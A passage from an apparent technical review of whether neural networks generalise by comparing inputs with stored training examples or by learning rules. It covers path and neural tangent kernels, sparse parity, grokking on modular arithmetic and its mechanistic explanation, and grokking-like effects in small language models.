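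Domingos also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations because, on his account, gradient descent only selects features from a space that the architecture fixes in advance. He thinks the theorem helps explain why networks can reproduce whole training examples, and why their accuracy can fall quickly as an input moves away from the nearest training example.

The theorem alone doesn't imply that accuracy falls with distance from the training examples. Domingos himself notes that the peaks of a sine wave are all close in gradient space, however far apart they are in the input. A new input can therefore be far from all the training examples and still be very similar to some of them under the path kernel. Whether accuracy falls with ordinary distance depends on the kernel, and the theorem covers every differentiable model, including ones that extrapolate perfectly.

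### A straight line through two points

The model y = wx, with its single parameter w, is a good test because one can follow every step by hand. In this example, w starts at 0, and gradient flow on the squared loss fits the model to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2).

The gradient of wx with respect to w is x, so the tangent kernel is Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = x·xᵢ at every moment. The remaining errors are 1 − w and 2 − 2w, and therefore

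dw/dt = 1·(1 − w) + 2·(2 − 2w) = 5(1 − w),

which gives w = 1 − e^(−5t). As training continues, w approaches 1 and the line passes through both points. Example i contributes

∫ xᵢ e^(−5t) · x·xᵢ dt = x·xᵢ² / 5

to the prediction at x. At x = 10, the point (1, 1) contributes 2 and the point (2, 2) contributes 8. Together they give 10, the correct continuation of the line. 1-NN copies the value at the closest point and answers 2.

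The model is a kernel machine in the full sense, with kernel x·xᵢ and coefficients 0.2 and 0.4. Courtois and colleagues show that for linear regression the formula is exact even with finite steps. But the model doesn't behave like a nearest-neighbour rule. Its kernel can give a distant point a higher similarity than an identical one. For example, the similarity of 2 to itself is 4, while its similarity to 10 is 20. Even when the input is x = 1, the training point at 1 contributes only 0.2 to the output, and the one at 2 contributes 0.8. A sum over all examples need not favour the near ones, which is probably the most important objection to reading the theorem as support for nearest neighbours.

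The example also weakens the case for saying that the model "memorises" its training data. After training, the model consists of the number w = 1, and fitting the single point (3, 3) would have produced the same number, so nobody could recover the training examples from it. Computing each point's contribution requires the data and the whole history of training.

An example's contribution to a prediction is also different from its influence, which is how much the prediction would change if the model were trained without that example. The point (2, 2) contributes 8 of the 10 at x = 10, but training on (1, 1) alone still brings w to 1, so the prediction is still 10. The same is true of training on (2, 2) alone, so each point has zero influence.

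### Coefficients that depend on the new input

In an ordinary kernel machine, training fixes the coefficients, and a new input x affects the output only through the kernel. In Domingos's formula, the coefficients also depend on x, as he acknowledges in a remark after the proof. He considers this harmless because they still serve as example weights.

The path kernel alone doesn't determine how much a training example contributes to a prediction, which matters for the claim that the network compares inputs with stored examples. Suppose that training lasts two units of time, and that an example's remaining error is 1 during the first unit and 0 during the second. Input A has a tangent kernel of 2 with this example in the first unit and 0 in the second. For input B, the order is reversed. The path kernel is 2 for both, so by that measure both are equally similar to the example. But the example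 contributes 2 to the prediction for A and nothing to the prediction for B, because there was no error left to correct by the time B became similar to it.

If the coefficients could depend on x in any way, the formula would be empty. One could write any function as a "kernel machine" by picking a single example with K(x, x₁) ≠ 0, setting its coefficient to f(x) / K(x, x₁) and setting all the others to zero. The theorem has content only because its coefficients come from the training history. Courtois and colleagues find the dependence on x hard to interpret and prefer the formula before the last step. They point out that the derivation gives an exact kernel machine for the network's rate of change at each moment. The finished network is the sum of many such machines over training, each with its own kernel.

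### The neural tangent kernel: when the kernel stays fixed

The difficulty disappears if the tangent kernel stays the same throughout training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that this happens in the limit of very wide networks, where the kernel is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Many authors also use this name for the kernel of a finite network, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the empirical neural tangent kernel. The empirical kernel depends on the current parameters and can change at every step.

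The kernel is more stable in a wider network because learning is spread over more parameters. If an output is 1/√m times a sum over m units, each with its own weight, then changing every weight by about 1/√m is enough to change the output by about 1. With 10,000 units, that is 0.01 per weight. As m grows, each parameter stays closer to its random starting value, so the gradients, and therefore the kernel, hardly change.

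With a fixed kernel and squared loss, training ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the coefficients solve the equations Σⱼ aⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ), one for each training example i. The new input x doesn't appear in these equations, so the same coefficients serve every prediction. In this limit, Domingos's description is right without qualification, apart from the starting term f₀.

In this regime, the network does not learn a representation. As *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains, it behaves as a fixed feature extractor, with features that depend on the architecture and the random initialisation but not on the data. Width alone does not determine whether a network is in this regime. According to *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026), the scale of the initial parameters and the network's parametrisation can determine whether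 it behaves like a fixed-kernel method or learns features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues, from measurements at widths of 10,000 and 30,000, that ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers can keep changing their last hidden layer even when very wide.

### Networks that become exactly 1-NN

The strongest formal result in favour of the nearest-neighbour claim concerns networks that are infinitely deep as well as infinitely wide. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) starts from the fixed-kernel limit, lets the number of layers grow without bound, and proves that the result is one of three classifiers. Which one depends on the activation function φ, through the averages of φ(z) and its slope φ′(z) over a standard normal variable z.

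| Average of φ(z) | Average of φ′(z) | Limiting classifier | Example of φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | 1-NN | (x² − 1)/√2 |
| zero | not zero | singular-kernel classifier | (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 |
| not zero | any | majority vote | ReLU, max(x, 0) |

The majority vote gives every new input the label that is more common in the training set. A singular-kernel classifier adds up the labels of all training examples, weighting each by roughly 1/distance^β for some exponent β, so an example's weight grows without limit as its distance from the new input shrinks.

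Suppose a new input has one red training example at distance 0.1 and three blue ones at distances 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. 1-NN predicts red and the majority vote predicts blue. With β = 2, the red example has weight 100 and the blue ones total 21.4, so the singular-kernel classifier predicts red. With β = ½, the red weight is 3.2 and the blue total is 4.8, so it predicts blue. The rule approaches 1-NN as β grows and the majority vote as β shrinks. When β equals the dimension of the data, the classifier's error approaches the lowest possible error R\* as the training set grows, whereas 1-NN's error can remain as high as twice R\*.

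The first activation function in the table shows how depth produces 1-NN. In an infinitely wide network, each layer with this function squares the cosine similarity between two inputs. Suppose two training examples have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the new input. After five layers the similarities are 0.034 and 0.0008, so the closer example's similarity is 43 times larger, and each further layer squares that ratio. The tangent kernel, which depends on these similarities, ends up with all its weight on the closest example. Closeness is measured by L2 distance between the raw inputs, so these networks are nearest-neighbour classifiers with a fixed distance.

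The theorems need strong conditions. The networks are fully connected, with no bias terms, and their initial weights have the scale that the fixed-kernel limit requires. The data have two classes, and the inputs lie on the unit sphere with no negative coordinates. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also leave out the random output of the untrained network, which amounts to averaging over infinitely many networks with different random starts. Their proofs for the majority vote cover most activation functions with a non-zero average, including ReLU, but leave some borderline ones open.

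ReLU is the case closest to practice. Its average is about 0.4, so the limit is the majority vote. Each layer raises the similarity between different inputs, and the kernel's value for any two of them, near or far, approaches a quarter of its value for an input and itself. The network still fits the training set, but it gives every other input the more common label, so it has memorised every example of the rarer class.

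ReLU networks used in practice do not simply take a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, a majority vote would do no better than guessing, and ordinary convolutional networks easily beat that. The theorems prove that a network trained by gradient descent can be exactly a 1-NN classifier, but they give little reason to think that the networks people use are close to one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens at finite width and depth.

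### What networks learn in small tasks

Courtois and colleagues tested Domingos's account on tasks with a known correct answer. They reasoned that if a network only compares new inputs with stored ones, it should do well on inputs near its training examples, but there is no reason to expect it to do well on inputs far from them.

The first task was to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points inside a disc of radius 0.5. A network with three layers, ten units wide, trained on 1,024 points, classified all of them correctly and placed its boundary at a radius of about 0.75. The 100 training points most similar to a given input under the tangent kernel were much the same as its 100 nearest neighbours in the plane. This fits the nearest-neighbour view, but the task can't separate the two accounts, because with enough training points 1-NN also puts its boundary halfway between the disc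 and the circle, at 0.75.

Another task does distinguish them. Each input was a row of 64 positions, two containing a 1 and the rest a 0, and the network had to decide whether position 32 lay between the two 1s or on one of them. After training on 1,024 examples, the network correctly classified all 2,016 possible rows.

Nearest neighbours in the input space are useless for this task. The closest rows to any row are those that share one of its two 1s, all equally far away. Counting the cases shows that if every other possible row were stored and all the equally close ones voted, "yes" would win every time, which is the right answer for 1,055 of the 2,016 rows, or 52%. The tangent kernel also ranked the rows that share a single 1 as the most similar, but the network's answers were correct everywhere. Courtois and colleagues concluded that the network had found an optimal algorithm. They had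 trained it by plain gradient descent, so the formula applies to this network as much as to networks that fail.

In the main experiment, Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs a whole image, to fill in the outlines of 10,000 computer-generated shapes. A simple algorithm does this perfectly by going along each row of pixels and switching between outside and inside at each crossing of the outline. The network scored 99.80% on intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true shapes share, divided by the area that they cover together. It also filled in some tricky shapes that it had not seen in training, but on a much more convoluted shape its score fell to 51%.

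They also designed a network that could run the crossing algorithm exactly on single rows of 128 pixels. With at least eight channels per layer, it learned the algorithm without help. Its error rate was about one in ten million when it was trained on rows with ten crossings and tested on rows with twenty. With fewer channels it failed unless training started very close to the correct parameters, and widening one of its filters also made it fail. A larger version with extra layers found only an approximate solution, with an error of about 0.0001 on rows with four crossings, 0.001 with ten and 0.01 with twenty.

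Courtois and colleagues conclude, like Domingos, that "a network only learns based on similarity", with no guarantee of extrapolating. They seem right about the lack of a guarantee, and the networks did fail, but the experiments do not show that comparison with stored examples caused the failures. The kernel for the shape task required too much computation, so nobody knows which training shapes influenced the U-Net's prediction. A network that had learned a slightly wrong rule, reliable for a moderate number of crossings, would have failed on the same shape. The theorem also holds for the networks that learned the correct algorithm, so it can't explain why others did not.

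### The kernel as a product of training

In more recent work from the same group, Guo and colleagues examined the kernel itself. They repeated the circle task with a narrower gap, so that the 100 nearest neighbours of many inputs in the plane included points from both classes. The 100 most similar points under the tangent kernel also came from both classes at the start, but came to share the input's class as training went on. They found the same change in small samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where the kernel showed no clear division by class at the start, but after training similarity was high within classes and close to zero between them.

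The claim that prediction amounts to comparison therefore has the same weakness as k-NN on learned representations, because training produced the similarity that the comparison relies on. The two views are closely related. Courtois and colleagues point out that in a network with a linear last layer, the gradient for that layer's weights is the representation that enters it, so the tangent kernel includes the dot product of the two inputs' last representations as one of its terms. They also show that if such a network classifies every training example correctly, a linear rule on the gradients can do so too. Guo and colleagues trained a linear SVM on the gradients and found that it separated the classes well, but Courtois and colleagues' argument implies that this result was largely unavoidable on the training set.

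Guo and colleagues also tested inputs of unfamiliar kinds. When a network was trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, its gradients for the digits 5 to 9 formed no distinct clusters. Handwritten letters had low similarity to all the digits. *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, a talk given in June (Morel, 2026), reports that a network trained on handwritten digits got 77 of 100 printed digits right. The paper treats these results as failures of extrapolation. That seems too pessimistic for the printed digits, since guessing would get about ten right. Neither source reports how 1-NN would do on the same images.

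In a small regression example, Guo and colleagues fitted the line y = 2x + 1 with six ReLU units, on inputs from 0 to 1.98. One unit switched on only above x = 2, so no training example ever changed its parameters. On larger inputs it became active with its untrained weights and distorted the prediction. In terms of the theorem, the new input's gradient has a component that no training example shares, so training could not correct that unit's contribution. Distance from the training data would not have caused the error without the untrained unit.

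Morel sums up the group's position as "training as memory". On this view, the network stores its errors on the training examples along the path of the parameters, and a prediction retrieves them with weights from the kernel. This is a fair reading of the formula, but "memory" in this sense also applies to the straight line through two points, which contained no record of either point and gave the correct value at x = 10.

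### How far the kernel moves in finite networks

The fixed-kernel results describe real networks less well the more the kernel changes during training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured this change for ResNet20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by comparing tables of kernel values between training images at different points in training. The kernel changed very quickly during the first two or three epochs, then more slowly, but it did not stop changing, even with a constant step size. Other convolutional networks gave similar results.

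They then tested whether these changes were useful by training the network normally up to some epoch, freezing the tangent kernel, and continuing training with the frozen kernel. Freezing it at the start gives the classic fixed-kernel method. Freezing it after three or four epochs instead lowered the test error by at least a factor of three, and freezing it after 30 to 90 epochs essentially matched the full 200 epochs of ordinary training.

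Fort and colleagues also continued ordinary training with very small steps, which should bring it closer to the fixed-kernel limit. It still beat the frozen kernel if the switch to small steps came in the first few epochs, so the large steps of ordinary training are not the only reason for the difference. A kernel that depends only on the architecture and the random starting weights therefore describes these networks poorly, which counts against Domingos's suggestion that gradient descent merely selects from predefined features. It is less certain how far the finding applies to the largest current networks. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) describes the effect of kernel-like behaviour in state-of-the-art applications as unclear.

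Results from the later epochs fit his view better. After the kernel has developed for 15% to 45% of training, a weighted sum over the training examples with that kernel can produce the rest of the improvement. However, the frozen-kernel method starts from the network as it was when the kernel was frozen, so its accuracy includes everything the network had already learned while the kernel was still changing.

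## The view that networks learn rules that hold far from their training examples

Some of the networks that Courtois and colleagues trained found an algorithm that was right on every possible input, as one would expect if networks learn rules. On this view, training finds a formula or procedure, which the network then applies to new inputs whether or not they resemble the training examples. The best tests are tasks in which the training examples closest to a new input have a different label from it, because a classifier that relied on them would fail.

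### Why local learners need so many examples

The main theoretical argument for this view predates modern deep learning and concerns local learners, which base each prediction mostly on the training examples near the input. In *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) argue that a local learner needs examples in every region where the answer changes, even if the overall pattern is simple.

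Suppose a number line from 0 to 1,000 is divided into intervals of length 1, coloured alternately red and blue. To colour the line correctly, 1-NN needs at least one training example in every interval, or at least 1,000 in total. The rule fits in one sentence: a number is red if its whole part is even and blue if it is odd.

A kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel of the same width for every example needs at least half as many examples as there are intervals. Bengio and colleagues add a constant b to its weighted sum of Gaussian terms, and the sign of the total gives the colour. They rely on a theorem that such a sum over m examples can change sign at most 2m times along a straight line. The 1,000 intervals have 999 boundaries, so the machine needs at least 500 examples, however its weights are set. It also fails to continue the pattern beyond the data. Far from all training examples, the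 Gaussian terms approach zero, so every point gets the same colour, the one given by the sign of b. If b is zero, the colour is usually that of the closest example.

Bengio and colleagues leave open the possibility that such patterns can be learned. A learner that prefers functions with short descriptions, such as short C programs, could find the colouring rule from a few examples. This shows how finding rules would help a learner, but not whether neural networks find them. The theorem also assumes straight-line distance between raw inputs, so it does not cover a learned distance.

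### Parity, where the closest strings have the wrong label

A string of bits has even parity if it contains an even number of 1s, and odd parity otherwise. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so a string's nearest neighbours all have the opposite parity.

Suppose that 1-NN stores a random half of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits and predicts the parity of the others. Each held-out string has ten neighbours that differ from it in one bit and so have the opposite parity. If any of them is in the training set, 1-NN copies its label and is wrong. The chance that all ten are missing is about 0.09%, so 1-NN is wrong on about 99.9% of held-out strings. Bengio and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel on 4,000 of the 32,768 strings of 15 bits. It was wrong on 90% of new strings.

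Reversing the answers of a classifier that is nearly always wrong would make it nearly always right. Increasing k has the same effect in the 10-bit example. On average, a held-out string has five stored neighbours one bit away, all with the wrong label, and about 22 two bits away, all with the right label, so 21-NN is right on almost every held-out string. But this works only because the training set contains half of all strings. With 1,000 stored strings of 40 bits, the closest one typically differs in about ten bits, and the number of differing bits is about as likely to be odd as even, so no choice of k does much better than guessing.

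In a shorter paper, *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, the same researchers study parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. They prove that a kernel machine whose Gaussians all have the same width and are centred on d-bit strings needs at least 2^(d−1) of them to get every string right. For 10 bits that is 512. A random half of the strings would provide 512 centres, but they would almost certainly not be enough, because the proof implies that the strings left out must all have the same parity. If the Gaussians can be centred anywhere, 11 are enough, so most of the 512 are needed only because the centres must be possible training examples.

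### What networks do on sparse parity

Parity over many bits is hard for networks trained by gradient descent, as well as for 1-NN. A parity rule that uses the wrong set of bits, even if it omits only one relevant bit, is right exactly half the time. Partly correct rules are therefore no more accurate than guessing, so the gradient gives little information about which bits are relevant.

The problem is easier if only a few bits matter. In a sparse parity task, the label is the parity of k bits out of n, and the learner has to find out which bits those are. For 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three but about 126 trillion sets of 25. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that if the gradients contain a constant amount of noise, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows like n raised to a power proportional to k, whatever the network's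 architecture.

Researchers trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, in which only two, three or four bits determined the correct answer. For nearly every combination of architecture, batch size, loss and type of random starting weights, there was some step size at which at least 5 of 25 attempts reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers and the narrowest networks needed larger batches. In most training curves, accuracy stayed close to guessing for a long time and then rose sharply.

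Barak and colleagues give good evidence that such a curve does not come from a random search that eventually gets lucky. In a million attempts at one task, none succeeded unusually early, whereas some random searches would have. If learning were a random search, making the network much wider would amount to running many searches at once, but it did not speed up learning in proportion. The weights on the relevant bits were already growing during the flat part of the curve, and the loss began to fall visibly only once these weights were larger than all the others.

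A small example shows why the relevant weights grow. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of the relevant bits. There are five bits, of which only the first two matter, and a single ReLU unit whose weights all equal 1. If the loss is −y times the unit's output, the gradient for weight i is minus the average of y·xᵢ over all strings, where xᵢ is bit i and strings with a negative sum count as zero. The gradient is −0.1875 for each of the first two weights and +0.0625 for the other three, so gradient descent raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the rest, even though a single ReLU unit cannot compute parity. With more bits the difference is smaller, so detecting it takes more data.

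On sparse parity, 1-NN does poorly unless it stores a large share of all strings. If three of 50 bits matter and it has stored 1,000 strings, it is right only about 54% of the time, because the closest string is usually close in bits that don't matter. But if the distance counts only the three relevant bits, 1-NN is always right once it has stored an example of each of their eight patterns. A network that has learned to ignore the other 47 bits has in effect learned this distance. Sparse parity is therefore evidence only against the view that networks generalise like 1-NN with a fixed distance. Barak and colleagues also prove that no fixed kernel of limited size can represent all sparse parities well. This result applies to the tangent kernel of their narrow networks at the start of training, so those networks must have learned new features.

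In these experiments the networks received fresh random strings at every step. Barak and colleagues also trained a network with 100 hidden units repeatedly on small fixed sets of different sizes, with weight decay. When the set was large enough, training and validation accuracy rose together, and when it was too small, the network never found the rule. At intermediate sizes, the network fitted the training set first and became accurate on new strings much later, which is called delayed generalisation or grokking.

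### Modular addition

Most research on delayed generalisation uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero on reaching a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

The network usually receives each number as a one-hot list, which has a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. The number 5 is then as far from 6 as from 90. Two different sums with the same first or second operand are √2 apart, and two with neither in common are 2 apart. The closest training examples to 100 + 50 are therefore sums such as 100 + 3 and 71 + 50. None of them has the same answer as 100 + 50, because changing only one operand always changes the result.

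If the training set contains 30% of the table, a held-out sum has about 67 training sums in its row and column. The chance that it has none is practically zero, so 1-NN gets every held-out sum wrong. Unlike with parity, a larger k does not help. Up to about k = 67, every vote is for a wrong answer. Beyond that, the remaining training sums are equally far away, and every possible answer occurs about equally often overall. Even 100 + 50 is no closer to 50 + 100 than an unrelated sum is, although the two have the same answer.

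Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) were the first to report delayed generalisation on such tables, in *Grokking*. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Nearest neighbours are just as misleading here, except when a is zero. The researchers trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table. Training accuracy was close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely improved until 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million.

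The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In another task, the network had to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. When the training set was about 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point increased the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40% to 50%. The time to fit the training set hardly changed. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose closer together in time.

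The networks did not learn every rule, and failed to generalise on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the available training time, even with 95% of the table. The view that networks learn rules therefore has to allow for networks that fit their training examples without learning the short formula behind them.

### The algorithm inside a trained network

High accuracy on held-out sums rules out 1-NN with the one-hot distance, but does not show what the network does instead. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 converts the numbers into angles and adds the angles.

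For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The angle wa then goes around the circle k times as a runs through all 113 numbers. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The network's first layer turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
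3. For each possible answer c, the output layers compute cos(w(a+b−c)) from these values, and add up the results for several values of k.

The cosine is 1, its maximum, when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is true only of the correct answer. This network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the answer 37 for 100 + 50 scores 5, because all five cosines are 1, while 36 scores −1.97.

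One value of k would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong answers. With k = 14 alone, the answer 29, which is off by eight, scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1. With all five values, 29 scores 1.40 and the correct answer scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this description by changing the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from its outputs, the loss rose considerably. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. The middle of the network passes 512 numbers to the output layers, and if the network uses this algorithm, only ten directions among them should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving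 every answer the same probability. Because these tests intervene in the computation, they are much stronger evidence about mechanism than agreement between two classifiers' predictions.

The algorithm uses the training sums only to set the weights. To add 100 and 50, the network needs the angles for 100 and 50, regardless of which other sums it was trained on. However, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) also form a representation in which all sums with the same answer are at the same point. Each answer occurs about 34 times in the training set, so 1-NN on this representation would also get every held-out sum right. As with sparse parity, 1-NN with a learned distance fits the result, but only because the network has already added the numbers.

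The held-out sums are also "far from the training examples" only in a limited sense, because they are new combinations of numbers that appeared in training. If 50 had never appeared as an operand, no training example would adjust the weights that turn it into an angle, and the network could not add it correctly.

Other networks have reached similar solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to take pictures of two numbers and produce a picture of their sum. In the simplest version of the task, with one picture per number, the model generalised late and combined periodic features through the same trigonometric identities. But different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition, according to the review of earlier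 work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

### How weight decay favours the rule

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could follow its development before it affected validation accuracy. They tracked two measures during training, excluded loss and restricted loss. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after the five frequencies are removed from the outputs, and it is low if the network can fit those sums without the algorithm. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and it is low if the algorithm works well by itself.

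| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | falls sharply |

In the first phase, the network fits the training sums without using the five frequencies. It is still inaccurate on held-out sums, so this is mostly memorisation in the strict sense. In the second phase, it depends more and more on the algorithm, though its training and test losses hardly change. The sudden improvement on held-out sums comes in the third phase, after the algorithm has formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from what remains of the memorised solution, which acts as noise on new sums until training removes it.

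Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Storing thousands of unrelated answers takes larger weights than the trigonometric algorithm, which uses the same few frequencies for every sum. Once both solutions fit the training set, moving from storage to the algorithm reduces the penalty without increasing the training loss. As this explanation predicts, the sum of the squared weights fell during the second phase and more steeply in the third.

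Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to generalise with less weight decay, and did not generalise at all without regularisation (a penalty or other restriction that favours simpler solutions). Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most other changes to training. But in their run on division modulo 97, the network eventually generalised without weight decay. Weight decay therefore cannot be the only possible cause of generalisation, although it seems to be the main one in Nanda and colleagues' experiments.

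### Delayed generalisation without a neural network

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation in models much simpler than neural networks, so the delay alone may not be evidence that a network has replaced stored answers with a rule.

One was a linear model with four inputs, x, x², x³ and sin(100x), of which only x was useful. They trained it on two points by gradient descent with weight decay. It classified both training points correctly early on, but validation accuracy did not catch up until between 1,000 and 2,000 epochs. To get this result, they had to start the weight on x at 0.0005 and the other three at 0.9. The model first fitted the points using the useless inputs, and weight decay then slowly removed those inputs' influence. One can call this learning a rule, but the model was a weighted sum of the same four inputs throughout,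 so it involved no new algorithm.

The second model, a Gaussian process, is more relevant to nearest neighbours because it predicts through a kernel, much as a kernel machine does. Miller and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel with adjustable lengthscales, which determine how much a difference in each input counts. Each example had three bits, whose parity was the label, and 37 irrelevant random numbers. Here too, validation accuracy rose long after training accuracy. When they removed the part of the loss that penalises complexity, the model no longer generalised, so the delayed rise disappeared.

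Suppose the random numbers follow a standard normal distribution and all lengthscales start at 1. The 37 irrelevant inputs then add about 74 on average to the squared distance between two examples, while a difference in a relevant bit adds only 1. The most similar training examples are therefore similar mainly in the irrelevant inputs. Increasing the lengthscales of these inputs to 10 reduces their contribution to about 0.74, so the three bits matter most. The Gaussian process still compares inputs with the training examples after this change, but it measures distance differently.

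A method that explicitly compares inputs with examples can also show delayed generalisation if it learns its distance measure. This is a serious objection to treating the delay as proof that a network has stopped making such comparisons. The evidence that a network learns a rule for modular addition comes from Nanda and colleagues' analysis of its internal computation, and the delay alone would not have established this.

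### Why the delay varies

Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay in ordinary networks by adding irrelevant random bits to the inputs. On six arithmetic tasks, the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits. Researchers still disagree about what determines its length. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes the length of the delay as unexplained by earlier work and proposes an explanation based on norms, which measure the overall size of the parameters.

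Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain the delay as a race between fitting the training answers individually and finding the rule. They trained transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division. To time the first process separately, they gave each network an equally large set of random labels, which contain no rule, and counted the epochs until it had fitted 99% of them.

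They estimated that these networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. The training answers for division modulo 113 would take up about 43,000 bits if they were random, so a network with 55,000 parameters should just be able to store them. Networks well above that size still learned the rule without any delay, so delayed generalisation did not begin as soon as networks had room to memorise the answers.

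Speed explains this better than capacity. Song and Ye found that the number of epochs needed to fit random labels was roughly

12.07 · exp(11.1 f),

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. If they would fill half of it, fitting takes about 3,100 epochs. If they would fill a twentieth, it takes 21. The time needed to find the rule also falls as networks grow, but less steeply. Small networks therefore find the rule first, while large ones fit the answers first and generalise later. The size at which the two times are equal was correlated with the size at which every run had a delay, though it was consistently somewhat off.

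Song and Ye fitted formulas to both times using primes up to 139. The formulas predicted that, for primes above about 168, no network size would show a delay in every run. They tested this prediction on two larger primes, 197 and 199, and none of the sizes they tried had a delay in all ten runs. One weakness is that they measured the time needed to find the rule on the actual task, where the network may also be memorising.

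Some networks learned the rule without a long period of memorisation first. That delay depends on whether memorising is faster than learning the rule, so its absence does not mean that a network has failed to learn a rule.

### Larger models and natural data

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that delayed generalisation has little practical importance. It occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by starting training with greatly enlarged parameters, but attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed. Jeffares and van der Schaar also cite work suggesting that the jump often looks dramatic only because researchers plot accuracy rather than loss, which changes less strikingly. They still consider such cases useful for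 testing general theories of deep learning.

The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the delay than to the rule. The trigonometric algorithm would be just as real if validation accuracy had risen at the same time as training accuracy. The harder problem for the view that networks learn rules is that modular addition has a short, exact formula and no noise. Nobody knows a comparable formula for telling cats from dogs, so success on modular addition is weak evidence about how networks classify photographs.

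Language is a more natural test because grammar has rules. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on ordinary web text and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

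For each pair, they took the short phrase that contains the difference and the words needed to judge it. They then split the pairs by whether either version of this phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the pairs with familiar phrases before they did on the others. A sixth pattern met their initial criteria but showed no such lag, so they left it out of the main analysis. The lag was usually larger than when they divided the same pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, and the smaller and larger models gave broadly similar results.

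The models learned to judge phrases they had not seen, which is hard to explain by copying whole phrases. But the lag differs from the one on arithmetic tables, because the models did not first fit a fixed training set and may have seen many other examples of the same grammatical pattern before the test phrases. Phrases that occur in ordinary text probably contain more common words, which could make them easier, and random divisions do not control for this.

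The largest of these models is tiny by current standards. Muckatira and colleagues also question an earlier study that reported delayed generalisation in much larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each word. That study measured performance on other tasks after additional training, so the effect may not have come from the original training. It also identified the delay from the training loss, without comparing it with the loss on held-out examples.

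## The view that networks learn rules and memorise the exceptions

A table of sums modulo 113 has no exceptions, so a network that has found the rule does not need to memorise any of the sums. Most data are less regular. English forms the past tense of "jump" by adding "-ed", but no rule turns "go" into "went", so speakers have to remember it. A network may handle such data by learning the general pattern and memorising the examples that do not fit it.

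Infinite Faculty gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in many ways. A model that stores penguins as a special case can keep a simple rule for the other birds, but changing the rule to fit penguins may make the model worse at ordinary birds. If networks work like this, they should rely on a shared pattern for most inputs and resemble a nearest-neighbour classifier only on unusual ones.

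### Why it can help to memorise an example seen only once

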